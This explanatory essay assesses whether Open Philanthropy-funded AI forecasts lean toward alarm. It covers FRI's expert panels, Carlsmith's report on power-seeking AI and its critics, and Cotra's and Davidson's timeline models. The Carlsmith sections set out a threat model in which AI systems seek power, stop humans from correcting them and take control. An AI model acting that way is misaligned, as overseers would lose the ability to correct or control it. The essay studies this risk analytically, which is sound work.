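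The sample of twenty-two people was small, and the researchers knew of no earlier project that had used these measures on questions about AI, so they had nothing to compare the 5% with. But the study does answer the complaint that the XPT's sceptics had never heard the case for worry made well, since by then they had heard it and were not persuaded. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a peer-reviewed version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

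### A standing panel on the pace of AI

In the other, larger project grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. What seems to be an earlier version of the grant notice describes a narrower task, forecasting "the likelihood of potentially harmful AI capabilities" and developmental benchmarks. Both versions list the grant under Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. The panel that FRI built, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), covered much more than harm. Its early surveys included questions about electricity use, drug discovery, driverless taxis and people who use chatbots for company.

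In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy and another donor, Craig Falls. They surveyed 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That would be a large change, and the public expected only 10%, but it falls far short of the human-level or superhuman AI that the heads of the leading AI companies were predicting between 2026 and 2029. Most of the panel rejected those dates, a finding the paper's abstract emphasizes.

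FRI had to reword its report to correct one result. It had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would pick each description in 2030. A person certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, discussed the mistake. It could mislead readers in either direction, since it affected the slow scenario as much as the rapid one.

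The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

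People are likely to quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI, but it assumes that AGI arrives this century at all. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not falls somewhere in between. (This treats the medians as if they were one person's answers, which is only approximately right.)

The definition is also demanding. The AI has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. AI that could do the work of most lawyers and programmers but not of the best architects would not qualify, yet it might still transform the economy, or be dangerous, decades before the panel's date.

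FRI itself wrote in an earlier LEAP post, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Another example came during the spring survey. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four fifths of the growth the experts had expected by December had occurred in under three weeks.

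This makes 2050 look more likely to be too late than too early, though it doesn't show that the date is wrong, because software is only one of the occupations the definition covers. The panel had already moved in that direction. FRI had asked in 2025 how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

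### Experts who thought AI would raise the danger

FRI's study of biological risk gave the more worrying answer. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, affect that risk. FRI names no funder in its memo or blog post on the study, so the only tie to Open Philanthropy that can be established is general support for the institute.

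FRI asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. FRI then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025.

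The 1.5% annual risk was the experts' answer to a hypothetical question about a test result in early 2026 that most of them did not expect until after 2030. They may have pictured a far more capable AI than o3, and they might well have lowered their estimate on learning that an existing model had already passed. Their answer therefore does not show that the risk was already 1.5% a year.

A later FRI survey supports this reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question after o3 had passed the test. Their median answer was 0.3%, no higher than the first group's starting point, although the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Superforecasters made up a larger share of this second group, so the comparison is rough.

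The same forecasters also predicted the result of a laboratory trial in which novices tried to do some of the work of building a virus. They expected 27% of the novices with chatbots to complete the main tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet, but the chatbots gave no measurable help. After FRI told 65 of the forecasters this result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

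Experts in the first study also expected safeguards to lower the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A sceptic might point out that this supports spending on the sort of safety measures that Open Philanthropy favours.

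### Whether FRI leans one way

Other people make most of these forecasts, but FRI chooses whom to ask, writes the questions and decides which answers to put first. If its funding biased the studies, it would have done so through those choices.

The choice of experts probably made little difference to LEAP's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, and few of them were statistically significant. The superforecasters, whom FRI did not pick for their views on AI, mostly agreed with the experts.

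The questions are more open to criticism for bias. A survey that asks how risk would change if AI became as good as top virologists at fixing failed experiments is unlikely to produce an estimate lower than its baseline. Funders' concerns may partly explain why the survey was done. This is bias in the choice of topic, though, and the experts were free to answer that the risk would stay the same.

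FRI has reported that its forecasters erred in both directions. It said that experts underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks, and that forecasters had expected far too much of chatbots in the laboratory. The first finding suits a funder worried about AI, but an institute that wanted to please Open Philanthropy could have played down the second and left the contrast with the AI companies' predictions out of the LEAP abstract. This counts against the idea that FRI shades its conclusions toward alarm, though a handful of studies cannot rule out a slight lean.

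One incentive weakened in February 2026, when Coefficient Giving announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI and forecasting that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. FRI's general support had come from the forecasting programme, so FRI has less reason to hope for a renewal. It could still apply for money from the AI programme, which paid for both the adversarial collaboration and LEAP.

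## Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

FRI is an independent institute that gets much of its money from Open Philanthropy, whereas Joe Carlsmith was an Open Philanthropy employee. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimated a 5% chance that by 2070 AI systems would permanently take power from humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe. A year later he raised the figure to more than 10%. Open Philanthropy paid outsiders to review the report, and their estimates ranged from almost zero to 77%. A panel of superforecasters, which it also funded, gave 1%.

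Carlsmith, who has a doctorate in philosophy, joined Open Philanthropy's staff full-time at the beginning of 2019. He left in 2025 to work on the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. As an employee, he had the closest kind of funding tie, and Open Philanthropy was paying him before anyone knew what he would conclude. He thanks Nick Beckstead for guiding the investigation, and Berger, Karnofsky and Cotra commented on earlier stages of the work. So did Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who both think the danger is far greater than 5%. If Open Philanthropy's staff were under any pressure to produce frightening numbers, Carlsmith would have been fully exposed to it.

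### The six premises

Carlsmith begins by arguing that money, information and freedom from interference help with almost any aim, so an AI system that plans well would have a reason to acquire them. If its goals differed from the ones its designers intended, people would try to correct it, and it would have a reason to stop them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

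Carlsmith limits the argument to systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and model the world accurately enough to represent what they would gain from holding power over people. The report then gives six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

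1. Timelines, 65%. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives, 80%. People have strong reasons to build them. The other 20% is mainly the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems could do most of the work.
3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. Developers choose systems by how they behave and have little direct control over their goals. On the other hand, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, and companies to fear lawsuits and public anger.
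4. High-impact failures, 65%. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith thought that smaller incidents would come first and might prompt a response, but he was pessimistic about international coordination.
5. Disempowerment, 40%. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from losing the world.
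6. Catastrophe, 95%. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe. Someone might deny this if they expected the AI systems to create a good future themselves.

Multiplying them gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith called this number "highly-unstable" and said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. He got about 1% when he used low values for every premise and about 40% when he used high ones. He also described the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false, and he would have added a percentage point or two to account for this. The estimate excludes other AI catastrophes, such as people using obedient AI to seize power.

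The report does not argue for the 65% on timelines. Carlsmith based it on his own view of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy investigations, and he invited readers to substitute their own estimates. Doing so can change the result considerably. A reader who treats both timelines and incentives as certain, and keeps his other four numbers, gets about 10%.

### The revision to more than 10%

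In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%. He explained the change in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). His original 5% estimate included a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of system would exist by 2070, which implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if it did (5% divided by 65%). Soon after publishing, he noticed that this would commit him to about a 92% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe on the day people built machines that could out-think them in science and strategy. He expected to be far more worried than that.

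Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. A person at 5% who gave a 60% chance to ending up at 10% would have an average future estimate of at least 6%, so their current estimate should already be that high. By this rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that his later revision was less likely than not. He asked whether he had received enough worrying evidence since then to justify it. He thought that he might have, but that he might also have been wrong the first time, in which case it was best to say "oops".

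Critics could object that Carlsmith imagined how frightened he would be and then counted the fear as evidence. He considers this objection himself. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are in their seat, and they should not raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith says that whether to trust his future reaction is a judgement call, and he sides with his future self, who will have more information. But in 2022 he had only a guess about how he would react to that information. He could not consistently keep both the 5% estimate and his expectation of being badly worried, but he could also have resolved the inconsistency by deciding that he would be worrying too much.

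The people around Carlsmith may also have influenced him. In the report, he said that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it, and that he was too, since he had chosen to work on it at Open Philanthropy. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways that were hard to correct. A drift toward his colleagues' level of worry would look much like the change he describes, and nothing he has published can rule it out.

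### Whether 5% is a low number

The XPT's superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI by 2100, about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's original estimate. Part of the gap comes from differences between the questions. Carlsmith's question covers the permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, but it stops at 2070 and counts only AI that seeks power. His estimate is far below that of Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain if people build superintelligent AI with current methods.

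Carlsmith described his 5% estimate as a "disturbingly substantive" chance that people alive today would see humanity permanently lose power. Anyone who cites the report as evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff played down the danger has to ignore how he interpreted that figure.

The result also did not go against the funder's beliefs, since 5% fits the "low probability" in Berger's account. The estimate is weak evidence against the charge of alarmism, because an organisation that wanted the most frightening estimate available would have looked for one closer to Yudkowsky's. But a critic who thinks the true figure is one in a million would still call 5% an exaggeration, and would find it suspicious that the only revision was upward.

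### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy sent a draft to philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked them for "rough subjective probabilities", even though the claims were imprecise, because rough numbers were more useful than words like "plausible". A staff member collected the answers and passed them to Carlsmith by default, but reviewers could also send Open Philanthropy private remarks. Twelve reviews are public, two of them anonymous.

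David Thorstad, a philosopher who has since written several papers against the case for AI risk, gave 0.00002%, or one in five million. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad later thought even this was too high and doubted that estimating AI risk made sense as a method. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave 30%, and Soares gave 77%. All three reviewers had read the same argument, but the highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest.

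Such a wide range shows that Open Philanthropy did not send the report only to people who agreed with it. It also shows that the argument does little to narrow the answer. A reader can accept every definition and logical step and still arrive at almost any probability between zero and one, because the estimate depends on judgements that the report cannot settle, such as how governments would react to a disaster.

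In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called the report clear and well-reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that number was much too low. He doubted that the world would get useful warnings. He thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be close to being able to kill everyone, leaving little time between the first great disaster and human extinction. He also thought society would fail to act on any warning it did get. He called Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and was willing to bet that the world would not even ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

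In replies printed alongside the review, Carlsmith admitted that the Covid example was fairly compelling, but he pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that had provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he expected countries to ban research and threaten to bomb one another's computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough but thought it too specific a scenario to be likely. Carlsmith also said he was thinking about revising his 40% for disempowerment, because a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage was more likely to lose control completely than he had assumed. Some of his later increase may have come from this exchange.

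### Whether six premises push the answer down

Soares also objected to the method, and this objection has persisted. He argued that people like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step of an argument a probability of around one half. With n steps, the answer then drifts toward 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the results for three steps (12.5%) and six steps (about 1.6%). Soares feared that the number reflected the length of the argument more than the danger of AI. He and others call this error the multi-stage or multiple-stage fallacy.

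Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, but Soares doubted that people raise their later probabilities nearly enough to reflect that assumption. Suppose that four premises all depend on whether governments and companies are competent, and that there is an even chance that they are. Each premise has a 90% chance of being true if they are incompetent and a 10% chance if they are competent, so each has a 50% chance when considered alone. Multiplying the four 50% probabilities gives about 6%, but the right answer is about 33%, because the premises tend to be true or false together. To reach that answer, a forecaster would have to recognize that the truth of the first premise makes incompetence likely, and give the second premise 82% and the remaining two about 90%.

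Carlsmith had anticipated part of the objection. An appendix to the report gives a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The match offers little reassurance, because he had tried to make the versions agree and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. He also restated the argument as probabilities that each step would go well. Soares replied that this didn't change the structure, because humanity still lost only if it failed at every step. He suggested also listing conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. For example, someone might give 50% to humanity having at least 20 years to prepare, 75% to the technical problem being fairly easy and 60% to the research community being competent, which would make the chance of survival only 22.5%.

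Carlsmith answered that multiplying probabilities is right for claims that really do have many parts, such as a prediction that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. The skill, in his view, is working out how many separate things an argument needs. He thought three was close to the minimum here: AI of this kind has to arrive, making it safe has to be hard, and people have to fail. In reply to Soares's chain of three conditions for survival, he pointed out that humanity might not need all three to survive. He also doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up more than half of the total risk.

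Lifland made a related complaint. He thought that asking how a catastrophe might happen led people to picture one dangerous system and wonder whether somebody would stop it. But safety requires that no company or country ever deploys such a system, which is harder to achieve when many of them can. He preferred to ask how humanity could reach a position where the danger was nearly gone. Carlsmith found this too broad for his purposes, since a good future depends on much besides power-seeking AI. He accepted, though, that the report could have put more emphasis on the need to stop every actor from deploying a dangerous system.

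The objection probably explains some of the gap between Carlsmith and his more worried reviewers, but not most of it. When Soares filled in all six premises himself, he got 69%, compared with 77% in three steps. He took the drop as support for his point, and it does suggest that more steps lower the estimate. But the drop was only 8 percentage points, and Soares's 77% was 72 points above Carlsmith's 5%, so most of the gap came from their different views of the world.

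### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions. Open Philanthropy does not usually publish pages about contracts of this kind, but it published one for this contract. Carlsmith (2023) writes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed that November.

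Good Judgment's 21 reviewers, ten of whom it classed as AI experts, had submitted their first forecasts in September, working alone. Their median for an existential catastrophe was 0.3%. Open Philanthropy may therefore have known when it agreed to pay that their forecasts were far below its own employee's estimate, which matters for the alarm charge. The reviewers later debated the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. The panel's numbers below are the medians of these final forecasts.

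| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Lifland | Good Judgment panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 75% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 80% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 30% | 0.2% |

The panel was more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Its probabilities for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. It was much less worried about the other three premises, which concern what would happen next. His probabilities for those multiply to 25% and the panel's to 0.5%. The superforecasters thought that people would probably build dangerous systems, or at least be able to, but would then limit the damage. Even so, their numbers imply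 about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070.

The panel's 40% for the last premise seems odd at first, since it means the forecasters thought the permanent loss of human power would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely an ethical question, on which a forecasting record carries little weight. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of the panel's probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%.

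### Three answers from one panel

The panel's median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but the median answer was 1% when forecasters were asked directly for the probability that all six were true. This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, since people gave a number five times higher when they didn't have to multiply. Two forecasters' answers fit that explanation. One gave an overall probability of 15%, although their six answers multiply to about 0.4%, and another gave 5%, although theirs multiply to less than 0.01%.

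Most of the reviewers, however, gave an overall number close to the product of their own premises. The medians are also a poor test, because the median for each premise may come from a different person, so their product may not match anyone's opinion. In September 2022 the gap was in the opposite direction, with the medians multiplying to 0.9% and a median overall answer of 0.3%. The later difference between 0.2% and 1% therefore only weakly supports Soares's objection.

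The panel also estimated that if AGI existed by 2070, there was a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity would have gone extinct or lost most of its potential because it lost control of an AGI system. Unlike the 1% figure, this estimate assumes that the technology arrives, and it covers 130 more years. The panel gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the part of the risk that follows from AGI by that date is 0.4 × 6%, or 2.4%. It had given an 80% chance to the kind of system in Carlsmith's report existing by the same year. The definitions differ, so the 40% and 80% estimates can both be right, but Carlsmith questioned whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a gap.

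A single probability of doom means little without its deadline, the event it covers, and the conditions it assumes. Someone could accurately quote the same panel of superforecasters at 0.2% to show that they dismiss AI risk, or at 6% to show that they share the worry. Comparisons with Carlsmith vary just as much. His 5% is 25 times the panel's product of 0.2% and five times its direct estimate, but his original numbers implied about 8% once the dangerous systems exist, which is not far from the panel's 6% given AGI.

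The median also doesn't show how widely the 21 reviewers disagreed. In the first round, one put the overall probability at about one in 50 million, and others gave 12% and 15%. One reviewer gave two answers, 20% and around zero.

### Why Carlsmith moved only somewhat

Carlsmith wrote that he had updated toward the superforecasters, but not heavily. He had read some of their reviews, and their arguments had not changed his mind much. He was also unsure how far to trust their forecasts alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a record. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people who had looked at AI risk thought it was lower than he did, so finding 21 more did not surprise him much.

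The doubt about distant questions is reasonable, given how the superforecasters in the XPT did on AI over just three years. His claim that he had already taken such evidence into account is harder to assess, because anyone can say afterwards that they expected unwelcome evidence. He thought he would have predicted that the panel's numbers would be lower than his own, but he admitted that he had not written down a prediction beforehand.

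Carlsmith still accepted that the superforecasters' lower numbers should make him at least slightly less confident, since higher numbers would have made him more confident. He also suspected that the superforecasters' advantage might lie in how they weighed the considerations, which their written arguments would not necessarily show. The review, the XPT, and the fact that neither markets nor academic economists seemed to expect explosive growth from AI left him "somewhat more skeptical" of his own reasoning, but he did not give a new estimate.

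## Open Philanthropy's own forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive

Carlsmith's 65% for timelines drew on other investigations at Open Philanthropy. The best known is a 2020 forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. In 2021 Tom Davidson, another employee, put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%. Both forecasts were staff work, like Carlsmith's report. Many people who study the question, including Cotra, now think both timelines look too long.

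### Six ways to guess the computing required

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) based her forecast on the computing power needed to train a transformative model. She estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) training would take with the methods of 2020, how quickly better methods would reduce that number, and how many operations the biggest spender could afford in each later year. In her model, transformative AI becomes feasible once that spender can afford the operations required.

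Nobody knows the required number, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. She assumed that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient, so her model would perform 10¹⁶. Based on existing neural networks, a model that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bigger networks need more training data. In the lowest-compute version of this calculation, training takes about 10³¹ FLOP, equivalent to running the model for 10¹⁵ seconds, or some 30 million years, of experience at its own pace.

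The total depends heavily on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model must act before it gets one useful signal about how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets a signal immediately, while one learning to run a research project might wait months. If each signal takes a year instead of a second, training takes about 30 million times as much computation. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split the neural network comparison into three.

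| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Years for better methods to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while a person grows up, scaled up | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized model, lessons of seconds or minutes | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 |
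| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized model, lessons of hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized model, lessons of months or years | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 |
| Evolution | Everything animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% | – | – |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that our average ancestor's brain performed about 10,000 operations a second, similar to a nematode worm's, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Over a billion years, this comes to about 10⁴¹ operations. She thought engineers could do better than evolution, which works with noisy signals and far larger populations than it needs. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had taken fewer operations than these ancestors performed in one second. She therefore gave a 90%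 probability that this amount of computation or less would be enough to train transformative AI.

She also ruled out the possibility that transformative AI could be trained with less than the 10²³ FLOP used for AlphaStar, and lowered the probability that anything up to 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough. She reasoned that if a training run of AlphaStar's size could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it.

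Cotra chose the weights using her own judgement, and she acknowledged that they depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that, with her best guesses, the model gave an 8% chance that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's overall view at the time was similar, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

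She released the draft on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked readers not to share its charts on social media, partly because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". This request suggests that she did not intend the draft to frighten people.

### One anchor worked through

Training the short-horizon network requires 10³¹ FLOP in 2020, and the requirement halves every three years. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold each year.

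| Year | FLOP required | FLOP in the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 2.0 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2030 | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |

In 2025 the training compute required is about 6,300 times what the largest training run uses. The gap shrinks by a factor of about 6.3 a year, so it closes in a little under five years, around the start of 2030. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from larger runs, since better methods only reduce the requirement to a tenth of its 2020 level.

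If compute grows fivefold a year, the training run that crosses the line would cost about $100 billion at the hardware prices Cotra projected in 2022. That is within her model's spending cap of 1% of the largest economy's output, roughly $300 billion for the United States today, but it is unclear whether any company would pay that much. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, another rate based on Epoch's data, the lines cross in late 2030 instead.

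The assumption about better methods matters more. According to recent estimates, better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. If that rate had applied to this anchor since 2020 and compute had grown 3.6-fold, the requirement would be met around the end of 2026. Cotra also capped the total improvement for this anchor at about a hundredfold, and keeping that cap delays the date to early 2029.

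Each of these dates is the year when a mid-range estimate of the requirement becomes affordable if the short-horizon anchor is right, not a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra gave that anchor a 20% chance of being right.

### Why the report's date was later

Cotra expected much slower growth in training computing after 2025. Hadshar lists Cotra's assumptions as a $1 billion training run in 2025, after which spending would double and the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. At Cotra's 2022 prices, $1 billion would have bought nearly eight times as much computing as the largest known run actually used. But at those rates, the computing used would grow only about 1.7-fold a year. Even with the higher starting point, the short-horizon anchor would be met in 2033 or 2034 on her numbers.

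The weights on the anchors delayed the date further. Only 35% of the probability was on anchors that required less computation than the medium-horizon network, so the median depended largely on that anchor. Its requirement would be met in about 2033 under fivefold growth, and in about 2041 under the growth Cotra assumed. In the 2020 report, she also assumed that computing was somewhere between 6 and 14 times as expensive as she assumed in 2022. Each anchor covered a wide range of requirements, and the last 10% of the probability was on requirements that nobody would meet this century.

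In February 2026 Scott Alexander reassessed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of its inputs with Epoch's data. By his figures, Cotra was more accurate about compute than the post-2025 assumptions above suggest. He finds that she was close on spending and hardware prices, and attributes most of the error to her underestimate of algorithmic progress. She had methods improving about 1.3-fold a year, but the measured rate was about threefold. Her inputs and Davidson's implied combined growth from hardware and methods of 3.6-fold a year, while the actual rate was 10.7-fold.

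The mistake came from how Cotra adjusted her main source, a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened that halving time to between two and three and a half years. She reasoned, sensibly, that researchers could aim directly at an image test, whereas nobody had a transformative model to improve. But Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task and was faster on hard tasks. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and that some readers would want to adjust it the other way.

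This bears on the charge of alarmism more directly than the date itself. An employee of the largest funder of AI safety could use her judgement in reading a published trend, and she chose the slower reading, which made AI look further away. If the charge were true, we would expect the opposite. One choice doesn't establish her motive, though, and a researcher who wants sceptics to take her seriously may lean toward caution for that reason alone.

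### Arguments about the method

Yudkowsky rejected the approach entirely. He saw no reason to estimate how much computing engineers need from how much evolution or a brain uses, and he expected some new technique to make the calculation irrelevant well before 2050. Alexander concludes that the new technique has not appeared and that progress has stayed fairly smooth and measurable, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner.

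One part of the model, horizon length, is hard to test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that it is not a practical guide to how much computing a transformative model needs, because it is difficult to measure and developers can reduce the computing needed by, for example, teaching a model easy tasks before hard ones. Yet horizon length alone accounts for the difference between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ in Cotra's table.

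Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that Cotra had used single values for inputs such as the speed of algorithmic progress when she should have used ranges. This made the model's forecast look more certain than was justified. Alexander thinks this explains why the model gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as those now commonly forecast.

The framework's results also depend heavily on the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI at the AI Futures Project, recalls that he went through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, replaced her parameters with his own and got a median of about 2030. The XPT superforecasters' inputs gave about 2090, mainly because they expected spending to grow so slowly. A method that can produce 2030, 2050 or 2090 is useful for finding out what people disagree about, but it gives little independent support to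 any one date.

### Davidson's two reports

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated when AGI might arrive based only on how long people had been trying to build it, without using evidence about brains or neural networks. He started with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, under which the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. If each year since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, counts as one failed attempt, the chance for the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 20%.

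But the same rule would have implied that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of success in their first year. Davidson therefore started from a much lower probability, which he chose by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals. He called his method "semi-informative" for this reason. Starting at 1 in 300 and counting 64 failed years gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036.

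Davidson counted attempts by calendar year, but also by researchers' work and the computing used to develop AI. The last two have been growing quickly, which puts more attempts in the coming years and raises the probability. Combining the approaches gave him 8% by 2036, the central figure in Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, and other reasonable choices gave 1% to 18%. His 8% was lower than Cotra's 15% for transformative AI by the same year. Davidson's method ignores nearly everything known about how AI works, so its estimate is best used as a starting point to revise in light of other evidence.

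Davidson's second report, published in January 2023, supported shorter timelines. He kept Cotra's idea of a computing requirement but dropped the assumption that AI has no effect on AI research until it becomes transformative. In his compute-centric model, AI takes over one task after another. Some of those tasks are in software research and chip design, so methods and hardware improve faster, investors put in more money, and AI can take over the next tasks sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2053 to 2043. Davidson also thought there was a roughly even chance that fewer than three years would pass between AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them.

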